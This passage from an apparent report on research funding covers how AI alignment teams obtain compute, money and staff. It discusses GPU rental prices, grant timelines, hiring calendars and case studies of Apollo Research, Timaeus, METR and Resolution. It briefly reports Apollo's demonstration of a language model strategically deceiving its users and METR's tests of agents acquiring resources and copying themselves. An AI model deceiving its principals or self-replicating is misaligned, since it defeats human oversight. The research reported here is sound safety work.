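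Neither program suits research that a team may want to keep secret. ACCESS doesn't support proprietary or confidential work, and NAIRR requires users to make their research products openly available. Most alignment papers meet these terms easily. A team developing a way to remove a model's safeguards that it might not publish should pay for its own computing.

US nonprofits can apply to both programs, so this is less of an advantage for universities than it looks. ACCESS also accepts companies that will publish their results, but applicants must belong to an organization and use its email address, which excludes founders who haven't yet set up a legal entity. In practice, researchers at large research universities made up about 71% of users of national systems between 2014 and 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen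 and Taufer, 2026).

The current NSF award for ACCESS ends in 2027, and Allen and Taufer report that the form of a permanent NAIRR is still being worked out. In September 2026 the NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a NAIRR operations center (Bruch 2026). The NSF says the center will coordinate the computers' operators, run the application website and train users. That may make applying easier, but the number of GPUs depends mostly on other spending.

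In October, Georgia Tech opened Nexus, an AI supercomputer it built with NSF support for researchers nationwide (Georgia Tech, 2026). The NSF has also announced a program of state and regional computing hubs. A project that starts in early 2027 should get its first allocation under the present rules and not depend on a renewal late in the year.

### Public computers in the United Kingdom

The UK's AI Research Resource began with two supercomputers, Dawn at Cambridge and Isambard-AI at Bristol, and £250 million of public money. It serves universities, companies and public bodies. The government has promised more than £1 billion to make it 20 times as large by 2030, according to *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* (Salmon, 2026).

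Researchers apply through calls that set the number of GPU-hours, the length of use and the deadline, so the wait depends on which call is open. The machine also affects how soon a team can start. Isambard-AI has more than 5,000 Nvidia GPUs, which most AI software supports. Dawn uses Intel GPUs, so a team may have to adapt its code first. Some UK researchers can also use smaller shared machines. For example, researchers at Birmingham can request time on Baskerville and Sulis, which a public research council paid for.

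### Company credits and cloud money

Companies also give computing to academics, partly through NAIRR. In January 2026, Microsoft Azure, IBM and Voltage Park were offering cloud computing through it, while offers from Amazon, Google and Nvidia's cloud service were paused. Anthropic and OpenAI were offering access to their models. Applicants request an amount in credits, tokens (the units of text that models process) or dollars, and wait as long as they would for other NAIRR research allocations.

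Free access to a commercial model helps researchers test its behavior, but doesn't let them do interpretability research on it. A team that plans to provoke harmful answers should check the company's terms before designing the experiment. Groups that don't want an AI company to read their plans can keep their NAIRR proposals hidden from the private partners by requesting only government-funded machines.

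The most flexible solution is to include money for cloud computing in the grant. The team can then choose its chips and start without a second application, and its jobs don't slow down when other groups have deadlines. It can request as much as the funder will accept, though the university may charge overhead on the money. In May 2025, the University of California, Berkeley received a grant of $2,587,634 over three years so that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's lab could buy computing for AI safety research (Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* (2025)). That is about $863,000 a year, or three and a half times the reference project's $250,000.

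A campus cloud subsidy may not cover GPUs. The University of California, Riverside subsidizes its Google Cloud service but charges GPUs to the researcher's grant, according to UCR Research Computing's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. Researchers there who need free GPUs have to use the campus cluster.

### When the money is there but the university has to spend it

A professor with $250,000 for computing usually can't start using a cloud company's services the same day, because the university is the customer and its purchasing office has to approve the supplier. The office may ask for competing quotes if the purchase is above a certain amount. Lawyers may want to change the supplier's terms on liability or data, and security staff may want to know where the data will go. Cloud bills also vary from month to month, which makes them hard to cover with a purchase order for a fixed sum.

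How long this takes depends mainly on the supplier. If the university already has a contract with a large cloud company, the team may need only a budget code. A smaller GPU rental company may be cheaper, but if the purchasing office doesn't know it, every step applies. The reference project spends $50,000 a month on staff, so two months of waiting would cost $100,000 in salaries. The researchers could still write code and run small tests, but the main experiments would be late.

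An outside charity can sometimes do the buying instead. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) has supported university groups since 2017, including some at Berkeley, Oxford, Stanford and MIT. Groups apply, and BERI gives those it accepts free services and pays for things that would be difficult or impossible to get through the university. The researchers remain university employees. *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?* (sawyer, 2022) gives examples such as buying from a supplier the university doesn't support, paying monthly software subscriptions and hiring a research assistant on two days' notice.

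A funder can pay for a university group's computing by giving the money to a charity, such as the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), instead of the university. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,126,160 for BERI to set up a cluster for Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, buy computing and hire a part-time administrator to help run the cluster. A separate grant of $500,000 over two years covered stipends, software and computing for the center's interns (Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative CHAI Internships*). The university can't charge overhead on this money because it never enters the university's accounts.

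In a January 2022 survey, people BERI had helped estimated that 35% of the projects it supported would not have happened otherwise, and that another 54% would have been slower or taken more of their effort. But only 28 of the 58 people BERI asked replied, and they were rating a free service they might want to use again. The figures also cover every kind of help, from hiring to travel, so they don't show how many weeks a group saves by buying compute through BERI.

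If the charity buys servers, someone has to decide where to keep them, who will repair them and who will own them when the grant ends. Keeping them on campus requires the university's consent, and researchers still have to follow its rules on data and security. Renting compute avoids most of these problems. Researchers who move can also lose their support, as one survey respondent did after leaving the group that qualified for it.

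A funder should ask the university's purchasing office first. The money for Steinhardt's lab went to Berkeley itself, so a university can take a large computing grant directly even if groups there have relied on BERI. An outside charity is most useful when the purchasing office can't approve the chosen supplier before the researchers start work.

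## Buying compute as a nonprofit or new organization

A nonprofit usually has no campus cluster, so it pays for most of its compute, though in the US it can also apply for free time on public computers. Unlike a university group, it doesn't need a purchasing office to approve the supplier, so a founder with a credit card can sometimes start renting the same afternoon. For much of 2026, however, many suppliers had hardly any compute left to rent.

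### Estimating the GPU-hours

A team can most easily estimate a project's compute needs by timing a small version of the experiment. It then multiplies the number of GPUs by the hours per run and the number of runs, and adds an allowance for failures.

Suppose a fine-tuning run takes ten hours on four H100s, or 40 GPU-hours. Comparing six sets of training data with five repeats of each takes 30 runs, or 1,200 GPU-hours. Debugging, crashed runs and unpublished experiments could easily triple that to 3,600 GPU-hours, which would cost about $12,700 at $3.53 per GPU-hour. The tripling is a guess, but some allowance is necessary because published papers often understate GPU use.

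Training from scratch costs more. Two runs of the 6.9-billion-parameter model in the previous section would take 12,288 GPU-hours, or about $43,000 at the same price.

The reference project has $250,000 for computing. If it rented one server with eight H100s for a year, it would have 8 × 24 × 365 = 70,080 GPU-hours. The cost depends on which price the team uses. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) put one-year contracts at $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October 2026 an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74, while the median advertised rate was $3.53.

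| H100 price per hour | What it measures | Eight H100s for a year | Left from $250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.70 | One-year contracts, October 2025 | $119,136 | $130,864 |
| $2.35 | One-year contracts, March 2026 | $164,688 | $85,312 |
| $2.74 | Completed rentals, October 2026 | $192,019 | $57,981 |
| $3.53 | Advertised on-demand rates, October 2026 | $247,382 | $2,618 |

At the advertised rate, the server would use up nearly the whole budget and leave almost nothing for storage or access to commercial models.

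### Why the prices differ

Suppliers give a discount to customers who sign for a year, because those customers take on the risk of not needing the chips for the whole year. The two sides negotiate these prices privately. SemiAnalysis learns them by surveying more than 100 suppliers, buyers and sellers every month.

The index EconoTimes reported uses the prices customers paid in completed rentals. It gives more weight to larger rentals and includes only neoclouds, the cloud companies that specialize in AI chips. A small nonprofit may pay more than the larger customers that dominate the index.

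Nobody may be paying some of the advertised rates. Suppliers tend to change their on-demand prices rarely, so when demand rises they can run out of chips before they raise the price. The October median also came from only 36 listings.

The prices in the table come from different months, so the gap between $2.35 and $3.53 isn't purely a discount for commitment. In the single month of January 2026, on-demand H100s cost $2.20 to $3.00 and one-year contracts cost $1.50 to $2.05, according to the price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. At the midpoints of these ranges, the one-year contract was about 32% cheaper.

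### Four ways to buy

A team can rent chips on demand, reserve them for a fixed term, buy its own machines or pay a company for access to its models. The table shows what each option typically requires. The engineering times are rough estimates for a team that wants one server and has an engineer who has done this before.

| Choice | Paid in advance | Credit history | Minimum term | Engineering time |
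|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-demand rental | Little or nothing | A card is often enough, but new accounts may have low limits | An hour or less | About a day |
| Reserved rental | Typically 25% for three months or more | The supplier may want accounts or a guarantor | Often a month to a year | Several days, then some upkeep |
| Owned machines | The full price | Needed only for a loan or lease | None | Weeks, then repairs and maintenance |
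| Access to commercial models | Little or nothing | A card is often enough, but new accounts may have low limits | None | A few hours |

A one-year reserved contract charges for every hour, including hours when the chips sit idle, so whether to reserve depends mainly on how much the team will use them. At $2.35 reserved and $3.53 on demand, reserving saves money only if the team uses the chips more than 67% of the time. The figure was 68% at January's prices, so two-thirds is a reasonable rule of thumb.

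Small teams can fall short of that. A team that ran experiments only during a 40-hour week would use the server 24% of the time, and each useful GPU-hour would cost $9.87 instead of $2.35. Renting the same hours on demand would cost about $59,000, compared with $165,000 for the contract. Queuing jobs to run overnight raises usage, and AI agents that can start the next experiment themselves may raise it further. But most projects also have weeks when usage drops because everyone is writing or analyzing results.

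On-demand servers can also sit idle, and the renter is charged until someone turns them off. Eight H100s left on from 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday would cost $1,779 at the advertised rate. An automatic shutdown takes an engineer about an hour to set up and may pay for itself the first weekend.

A new team should probably rent compute on demand for the first month or two, measure its usage, and then reserve only as much as it keeps busy. This works badly during a shortage, when a team that waits to reserve may get nothing.

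Buying machines rarely makes sense for a one-year project. A single H100 card cost $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), so eight would cost $200,000 to $280,000, not including the server. A $30,000 card costs as much as 15 months of nonstop rental at $2.74 an hour, and the owner also has to pay for electricity, space and repairs. Spheron offers GPU rentals, so it has an interest in this comparison. An organization with several years of experiments planned has a better case for buying, especially if it can resell the machines.

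Paying for model access requires the least money up front and has become cheaper relative to renting chips. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices fell in 2026 while GPU rents rose, and attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis paid about $5 per million tokens for its own use of AI tools. At that price, the reference project's $250,000 would buy 50 billion tokens.

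Open-weight models can cut costs further. Ornn Data's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026) found that the cheapest suitable open-weight model could complete a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model. Running an open model on rented GPUs lowered the cost to between $0.12 and $0.35 per million output tokens.

Those last figures apply only if the GPUs are fully used all the time. If a team used a quarter of their capacity, the cost would be $0.48 to $1.40. Teams will therefore often do better to pay another company per token when they only need a model's answers, and to rent GPUs when they need access to the model's internals or do their own training runs.

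### When money did not buy compute

The price of one-year H100 rental contracts rose 38% in five months. Until late 2025, many people in the industry had expected H100 rents to fall as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, including the B200, became available. SemiAnalysis attributes the increase to demand for AI agents, video and image generation, and open-weight models. Memory chips had also become so expensive that some cloud companies delayed or dropped plans for new servers.

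By March 2026, on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of GPU. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the suppliers it asked had none. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September, and some large neoclouds had stopped renting single servers. That last change was particularly bad for alignment teams, since a project of this size would want a single server.

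SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps AI companies find GPUs, so it may benefit when buyers feel urgency. But other reports also describe scarcity. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* (10 October 2026) described rivals forming alliances and executives intervening personally to get compute. 华尔街见闻's *硅谷AI现状*, a Chinese report, reported that some cloud companies were asking start-ups for multi-year contracts, up to 30% payment in advance and a payment guarantor.

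A new nonprofit would struggle to meet those terms because it has no financial accounts to show and its grant may last only a year. An established nonprofit with savings is in a better position, but it would still be a tiny customer compared with the AI companies that were renewing their contracts to keep access to old chips.

A founder who watched only a general price index might have missed the shortage. SemiAnalysis also publishes a composite that combines market prices with contract surveys and gives extra weight to hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. The composite fell slightly, from $2.84 in October 2025 to $2.80 in March 2026, while one-year contract prices rose sharply and on-demand chips sold out. Founders have to ask suppliers directly to find out what is available.

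During a shortage, paying more for compute can be better than waiting a long time for it. The reference project spends $50,000 a month on staff. It would use 5,840 GPU-hours to run eight H100s for a month, so paying $4.70 per GPU-hour instead of $2.35 would add about $13,700. Even at $12.29, the highest rate Spheron listed, the extra cost would be about $58,000, close to a month of salaries. Researchers can do some work while they wait, but a funder should let a team pay above the budgeted rate for a month or two.

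### The market in early December 2026

Supply has since loosened. Some AI developers are reselling rented computing they don't need, according to McKay's *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute* (3 December 2026), which cites The Information. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in recent weeks. Parekh's *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (2026) adds that Anthropic has returned chips it was renting, and that curbs on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips abroad may free up more.

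It is less clear that a small team will pay less. Multi-year contract prices have fallen considerably, but indexes from SemiAnalysis, Silicon Data and Ornn show GPU rents holding fairly steady, according to McKay. Both can be true because the indexes rely mostly on neoclouds and could miss changes at the hyperscalers. Also, a discount on a three-year contract for thousands of chips doesn't necessarily reach someone renting eight for a few months.

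The available H100 prices are close together. SemiAnalysis lists its composite at $2.82 per chip-hour, the same as in January. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $2.95 for 28 November but doesn't name the source of its "implied" prices. With October's $2.74 for completed rentals, these figures suggest budgeting about $3.00 per chip-hour, or $210,240 for eight chips for a year. A team that can commit for the whole year should ask for a lower price.

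The B200 figures differ by far more. SemiAnalysis lists $3.68 in a row dated April 2026, while EconoTimes gives $9.52 for late November. The April figure may be out of date, and the November one may reflect a narrow or unusual part of the market. Prices already varied widely between sellers in the spring, when some customers paid Amazon $14 for spot B200s, which the supplier can take back at short notice. According to Parekh, SpaceX recently cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11, so prices near $9.52 are at least plausible for some buyers.

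With $250,000, a team could rent almost eight B200s for a year at $3.68 an hour each, but only about three at $9.52. SemiAnalysis updates its B200 index hourly, so a founder can check the current figure, but the team would need a written quote to know what it would pay.

Whether a B200 is worth its higher price depends on the experiment. At $3.68 an hour, it is a better buy than an H100 at $2.82 if it does more than about 1.3 times as much work per hour, which is likely for most training. At $9.52, it has to do more than three times as much work as an H100 at $2.95, and many small experiments won't achieve that. But the B200 has more than twice as much memory, so a trillion-parameter model that needs two servers of H100s can fit on one server of B200s.

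### Signing the contract and setting up

A quote per GPU-hour may leave out storage, fast connections between servers or technical support. The team should ask for the full monthly bill and check what happens if a server fails, whether the contract renews automatically and whether the team may sublet unused chips. During the shortage, suppliers could choose the start and end dates. With more capacity available, a small customer has a better chance of getting a three-month term or a delayed start.

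At $2.35 an hour, a 25% advance on the one-year contract would be $41,172. A new organization whose funder pays in arrears would need that on top of most of the roughly $187,000 in working capital calculated earlier. The organization may lose the advance if the supplier goes out of business, which is a reason for some caution about low prices from unfamiliar companies.

A compute contract should not run longer than the funding that pays for it. A team with a six-month grant and a one-year contract could owe about $82,000 for computing after the grant ends. Under Model A fiscal sponsorship, the sponsor would owe that money, and the sponsor's approval process can be much like a university's purchasing process.

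Buying from an AI company with spare capacity can be cheaper, but the team then depends on both that company and the cloud company that owns the chips. The team should see the cloud company's written permission to resell the capacity and find out who will respond if a server fails at night.

Setup involves creating accounts, installing software, copying models and data onto the server, and limiting who can use it. An engineer should run the project's real code for a few hours before the team commits to a long rental period, because two servers with the same chips can perform quite differently if one has slow storage or poor connections.

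### What alignment nonprofits spend

Few alignment nonprofits publish a compute budget. Form 990 has a line for information technology, but that line can include laptops and office software, and an organization may report cloud bills on a different line. The form also lists the five highest-paid contractors that received more than $100,000, which sometimes include cloud companies.

Redwood Research's 2024 return gives an unusually clear figure for computing: $623,121, which was 21% of its total spending, or about $104,000 per employee. The reference project budgets $62,500 for each of about four people, or about 60% of Redwood's figure. Redwood's figure may be somewhat inflated, because contractors don't count as employees but could have used some of the computing.

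One organization's spending isn't enough to establish a norm for the field. A group that mostly tests commercial models might spend a few thousand dollars per person, while a group that trains its own could spend more than Redwood. A funder can get a better estimate by asking a group for last year's cloud bills and the number of people who ran experiments.

The money may also come from a separate grant, as with Arcadia's application to Coefficient Giving. The team's main budget can then make its research look much cheaper than it is.

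### Credits and free access

Some funders provide computing alongside cash. The Alignment Project opened its first round with an offer of up to £5 million in Amazon cloud credits (Davidson, 2025, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*). The UK AI Security Institute says the Alignment Project also offers credits for using commercial models. Divided equally among 60 projects, £5 million would be about £83,000 each, but a theoretical project might need none and an experimental one several times that.

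Credits suit a new organization because it needs no deposit or credit history to use them. But they are worth less than the same amount of cash because they work with only one supplier, they usually expire, and the supplier may deduct them at its full advertised price. If that price were $7 per GPU-hour, $100,000 of credits would buy 14,286 hours, which a team with cash could rent for about $39,000 at $2.74 an hour. A funder comparing two offers should convert both into GPU-hours on the chips the team needs.

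The Alignment Project is closed, so a project starting now can't apply for its credits. Some investors also help the companies they fund get compute. In July, Y Combinator opened a GPU cluster for the start-ups it backs, according to 华尔街见闻. A public benefit corporation might get this kind of help, but a charity has no shares to offer an investor.

AI developers have programs for outside researchers too. Anthropic has given safety researchers free credits for its models. OpenAI's researcher program offered up to $1,000 in credits as of 2025, enough for a pilot study but only 0.4% of the reference project's computing budget. Applicants have to describe their research, and a developer can decline a project or change the program, so a team should budget for the normal price.

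The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, has run a shared cluster that safety researchers could use for free. It had 256 A100s in its early years, enough for many fine-tuning and interpretability experiments. It is unclear whether the cluster is taking new applicants in December 2026. A team should get written confirmation of access from the center, including how many GPUs it could use at once, before leaving GPU rental out of its budget.

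### What neither a university nor a nonprofit can buy

Renting compute doesn't give an outside team access to the internals of the leading closed models, because their developers don't sell the parameters. A team can therefore develop an interpretability method on open-weight models but can't check whether it works on the closed ones.

An outside team also can't save copies of a developer's model partway through training to see when a behavior appeared, or repeat the training run with some of the data removed. It can do both with a small model of its own, but the results may not hold for a model trained with thousands of times as much compute. Developers sometimes give selected researchers deeper access under a private agreement, depending on their trust and interest in the project. A professor or nonprofit director who already works with the developer's staff is more likely to get this access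 than a new organization with the same budget.

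## How long each takes to reach first results

A project goes through six stages between the initial idea and its first public result: a funder's decision, a contract, hiring, access to compute, experiments and publication. Experiments take about as long at any host if the people and GPUs are the same. How long the other stages take depends on the host, the funder and even the month the team starts. If a funder has already committed the money, the project can skip the first stage.

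### Finding the longest chain

Adding up the time for every stage overstates the total, because some stages can overlap. A team can arrange its computing while it hires, but it can't sign a grant agreement before the funder approves the grant. You can find the finishing date by listing how long each stage takes and which stages must finish before it starts, then working out when each stage can finish, from first to last. The longest chain of dependent stages determines the date. The durations in this table are invented to show the method.

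| Stage | Months | What has to finish first | Done by the end of month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application and funding decision | 3 | Nothing | 3 |
| Contract | 1 | Funding decision | 4 |
| Hiring | 4 | Contract | 8 |
| Compute | 2 | Contract | 6 |
| Experiments | 4 | Hiring and compute | 12 |
| Writing and release | 1 | Experiments | 13 |

The stages add up to 15 months, but some overlap, so the project takes 13. Getting compute could take two months longer without delaying the result, and getting the GPUs in a day would not bring it forward. If compute took six months, perhaps because of a chip shortage, the project would wait on compute rather than hiring, and the result would come in month 15.

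A host's quickest stage may not affect when the first result arrives. For example, a free campus cluster doesn't speed up the first result if the group is still waiting for a student to start.

A team can also save time by starting a stage early. In the example, advertising jobs when the funder says yes, before the contract arrives, would save a month. Advertising even earlier would save more, but good candidates may not wait for an offer that depends on a grant. Apollo Research (2024), a London organization that tests AI systems for deception, lost some people to industry because it lacked the money to make firm offers quickly.

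A university group or an established nonprofit usually has staff who can start pilot experiments on a few rented GPUs before the new hires arrive. In a new organization, only the founders can do this, and they are also doing the paperwork.

### How long funders take to decide

The Alignment Project planned to make all its first-round decisions within ten weeks of the application deadline, 10 September 2025. The UK AI Security Institute intended to tell applicants a week after the deadline whether they had reached the second stage. Shortlisted teams would then have four weeks to write a full proposal with help from an assigned adviser.

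The public announcement came in February 2026, more than 23 weeks after the deadline, and applicants probably waited no longer than that. The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, and a week was very little time to assess them. The fund also grew from £15 million to £27 million as new partners joined, which may have delayed the announcement.

The institute shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60 of them, which was 59% of the shortlist but less than 8% of all applicants. An applicant to a similar fund therefore has a fairly good reason to prepare job advertisements once shortlisted, but little reason to do so earlier.

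Coefficient Giving's call for technical safety proposals, which it ran as Open Philanthropy in 2025, began with a 300-word expression of interest. Staff expected to answer within two weeks and to decide within roughly two months of receiving a full proposal. An earlier version of the call, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), counted the two months from the application. The later version doesn't count the time spent writing the proposal, so if that took three weeks, the whole process would last a little over three months. These times were targets, and new organizations faced additional checks.

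One new organization, Resolution, secured funding much faster. It is a nonprofit for alignment theory and experiments, established in June 2026 according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Coefficient Giving confirmed a $160 million grant six weeks after the first conversation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Of the total, $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs, so the funder could act quickly without committing everything at once.

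Six weeks is unrealistic for most founders. Resolution's leaders included the chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and members of the team that had run the Alignment Project. A funder needs much less time to investigate people like that than two researchers it has never met.

Federal grants are slower. The NSF took an average of 6.49 months to decide on a proposal in fiscal 2025, up from 5.87 the year before, according to its *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan and FY 2025 Annual Performance Report*. Its target for 2026 and 2027 is an average of six months. It also aims to give 75% of applicants a decision within six months, according to FASEB's *Washington Update* (2026), a newsletter from a federation of biology societies.

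Neither target will be easy to meet. The 2025 average doesn't reflect that autumn's 43-day government shutdown, which began after the fiscal year ended. In a memo to staff, NSF (2025) described a significant backlog of unreviewed proposals and canceled review panels, with far fewer people to deal with them.

The NSF also rejects most proposals. Allen and Taufer report that its funding rate fell from 26% to 19% in fiscal 2025 and that the number of new grants fell by about a fifth. A professor who had a 19% chance each time and resubmitted immediately after a rejection would have a 34% chance of having a grant after two attempts and about 13 months. Reviewers' comments may improve the second attempt, but some programs accept proposals only once a year.

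| Funder | What the time covers | Months | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, plan | Application deadline to last decision date | 2.3 | – |
| Alignment Project, outcome | Application deadline to public announcement | 5.4 | Under 8% |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 target | Full proposal to decision | About 2 | – |
| Coefficient Giving, grant to Resolution | First conversation to confirmed grant | 1.4 | – |
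| NSF, fiscal 2025 average | Submission to decision | 6.5 | 19% |

In March 2026 the Department of Energy opened a $293 million call for AI in science, with the first proposals due about six weeks later. Allen and Taufer suggest that calls like this may favor institutions that already have a team, partners and administrators. A founder could spend most of the six weeks finding collaborators.

The contract can also add months. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 call for research on the safety of interacting AI agents, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, says that checking whether a recipient outside the US counts as a charity under American law can take up to 90 days, though it may go faster if the organization answers questions promptly. Independent researchers can apply, but they need a fiscal sponsor or another eligible nonprofit before the funders will finalize an award.

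### Hiring calendars

Most US doctoral programs take applications in December, make offers by about March and ask for answers by 15 April. Students start in August or September. A professor whose grant arrives in January can choose from that winter's applicants and have a student eight months later. If the grant arrives in May, the next new student starts 16 months later, so a four-month delay in funding delays the student's start by a year.

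Postdoctoral researchers can start in any month, though many finish their doctorates in spring or summer and want to move then. Some universities can't advertise or fill a multi-year postdoctoral position until they have several years of funding, so the professor can't search while a funder decides. Schmidt Sciences, which manages the Cooperative AI Foundation's joint call, normally pays one year at a time but will consider paying for several years up front if the university shows that its rules require this.

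Nonprofits can hire whenever they have the money. Timaeus, which applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to alignment, once advertised for researchers and engineers to start in April, when almost no doctoral programs admit students. Apollo Research grew from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months, and new employees could typically contribute to its main projects within one or two weeks.

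The next table shows when a person could start under each calendar. The start dates are based on five months for a postdoctoral search, which is a rough guess, and four months for hiring at a nonprofit, about as long as Arcadia took to build its alignment team.

| Who does the work | Money arrives in January 2027 | Money arrives in May 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Student already in the group | January 2027 | May 2027 |
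| New doctoral student | September 2027 | September 2028 |
| New postdoctoral researcher | June 2027 | October 2027 |
| New nonprofit employee | May 2027 | September 2027 |

A university can be the fastest host or the slowest. A professor whose student has just finished another project can start at once, but one who needs a new student may wait more than a year, and that student will also have courses to take. A funder can find out which applies by asking for the names of the people who will run the experiments and the dates they are free.

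### Experiments, coding agents and publication

The survey by Hao and colleagues put a typical project at about four months, before AI coding agents could do much of the work. Resolution writes that rapid improvement since late 2025 has made automated experiments feasible, but it doesn't estimate how much time they save. It also says that models still lack the best researchers' judgment about which experiments to run.

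If agents halved the four months of experiments in the 13-month example, the result would come in month 11, about 15% sooner. Even if the experiments took no time, the other nine months would remain. Agents might also shorten hiring if the team needs fewer engineers, but they can't make a committee meet earlier or get a student admitted in May.

Part of the experiment stage doesn't get shorter either. A training run that needs 32 days on eight H100s takes that long whether a person or a model wrote the code. Resolution warns that some of the models' mistakes will be very hard to catch, so checking may take up part of the time researchers save. It expects to begin with people and agents working back and forth on the same code, which is a smaller change than leaving agents to do a whole project.

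Agents can help with applications too. The Cooperative AI Foundation's call allows applicants to draft proposals with AI, as long as the lead researcher takes responsibility for their accuracy. Drafting faster helps an individual applicant, but if everyone does it, funders may have more proposals to read and take longer to decide.

Publication can take a day or most of a year. A team can post a preprint as soon as it is written, whereas conferences have fixed deadlines and take several months to review papers. Some teams wait on purpose. Apollo Research didn't share its interpretability work for its first six months because it feared that publishing would help others build more capable AI. The lack of outside feedback was a bigger drawback than Apollo had expected, and it was later unsure whether it had made the right decision.

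### Some dated cases

Few organizations publish enough dates to measure their time to first result. The table gives the best available cases, using the organizations' own accounts where possible.

| Team | Start | First staff | First public result | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, new under a fiscal sponsor | 29 May 2023 | About seven at launch | Demonstration of AI deception, early November 2023 | 5 |
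| Timaeus, new | Late October 2023 | Core team in place at launch | Preprint on how language models develop during training, 4 February 2024 | Just over 3 |
| METR, begun as a team inside the Alignment Research Center | 2022 | Beth Barnes, 2022 | Short update on tests of GPT-4 and Claude, 17 March 2023 | 3 to 15 |
| Resolution, new | June 2026 | Staff from two existing teams | None in its launch or grant announcements | – |

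Apollo Research's demonstration for the UK government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park showed that a language model under pressure could strategically deceive the people it was working for. Apollo later presented the accompanying paper at a conference workshop.

Apollo Research already had experiments under way at launch, while it was still raising money. It had some starter funding but was $1.4 million short of its first-year budget. The charity Rethink Priorities was its fiscal sponsor, so it didn't have to wait to set up its own legal entity. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) reports a grant of $1,535,480 that followed in June. Raising money still took Apollo's leaders much more time than they had expected, at the expense of research.

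METR's dates are less precise. The Alignment Research Center, then a small theory organization, hired Beth Barnes in 2022, and the new evaluations team grew there before becoming independent, according to PulseAugur's *ARC Evals is now METR*, which quotes METR's posts. METR calls 2023 its first full year of operation. METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023) came about 3 to 15 months after the team began, depending on when in 2022 that was.

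METR's first public report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), was a more substantial result than the March update. The team, then called ARC Evals, tested whether AI agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to unfamiliar problems, and described the work as a pilot study. Using the report as the end point instead of the update would add several months to METR's time.

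New university groups are missing here because they rarely have a clear founding date. A professor arrives, finishes old papers with former colleagues and gradually takes on students. For a group that relies on new doctoral students, the admissions calendar suggests a minimum time to first results. If the professor starts in September and recruits that winter, the group gets its first students a year after it opens. If their first project takes four months, the first result comes about 16 months after opening. A professor who brings a postdoctoral researcher along could publish much sooner.

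### What these dates can and cannot tell a funder

Several of the organizations in the table had started work before they launched. Timaeus (2024) says that the first two papers on its list were mostly or entirely finished before its launch. Counting them would make its time to first result zero. Its preprint of 4 February is a fairer first result, but the team had begun thinking about how to apply the mathematics to alignment about two months before the launch. Counting from then gives roughly five months instead of three.

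Timaeus also worked closely with Daniel Murfet's group at the University of Melbourne. *Developmental Interpretability*, a list of papers in this line of research, includes one from the Melbourne group dated October 2023, the month Timaeus launched. It credits both groups with the February preprint, so that preprint isn't evidence that new organizations reach first results faster than universities. Murfet later gave up tenure to direct research at Timaeus and then helped found Resolution, so all three kinds of host have supported largely the same research.

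The first results (a demonstration for politicians, a short update and a preprint) aren't comparable work either. They are also weak evidence of when an organization will do its most useful work. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) led with the organization's testing of OpenAI's o1 model before release, which Apollo could hardly have arranged in its fifth month.

Organizations that fail seldom write an account of their first year. If ten teams started, five published after four months and the other five closed without publishing, the survivors' average would be four months, even though only half the teams published anything. The founder of Formation Research, who started without a team, needed about nine months to make solid progress, and many founders are probably closer to that case than to Apollo.

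At Apollo, the time to first results depended heavily on the project. Its evaluations team had its first results after five months. Its interpretability team tried to build a new theory and method from scratch in about nine months, and the published experiments had mostly negative results. The two teams shared a payroll, leaders and a fiscal sponsor. Anyone comparing a university with a nonprofit could easily mistake a difference between projects for a difference between hosts if they ignored what each was studying.

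The cases support the conclusion that a team can produce a public result within three to five months of setting up a new organization if its members have worked together before and already know what they want to study. They give no reason to expect this of a founder who still has to find a team.

### Whether an early result is worth more

Resolution argues for speed because superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may arrive within a few years, and research that comes later may be useless. AI companies are working towards it with more money and quicker feedback than academics or small nonprofits have. Resolution also argues that researchers in different parts of the field need to exchange ideas often. If separate organizations did so every six months and superintelligence were three years away, they would have only six chances to build on one another's work.

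Resolution stood to benefit from this argument, since it was hiring and planned to raise more money. But some results do have a deadline. Apollo's demonstration reached ministers and officials because it was ready for the summit, and it would not have reached them a year later.

One objection to favoring quick results is that it rewards shallow work. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy said that fundamental research in any field often takes many years, or even decades, to produce usable techniques, although it thought there might still be time for such work on alignment. A funder who ranked proposals by time to first result would nearly always choose a test of an existing model over a theory of how models learn, and researchers would respond by proposing more tests.

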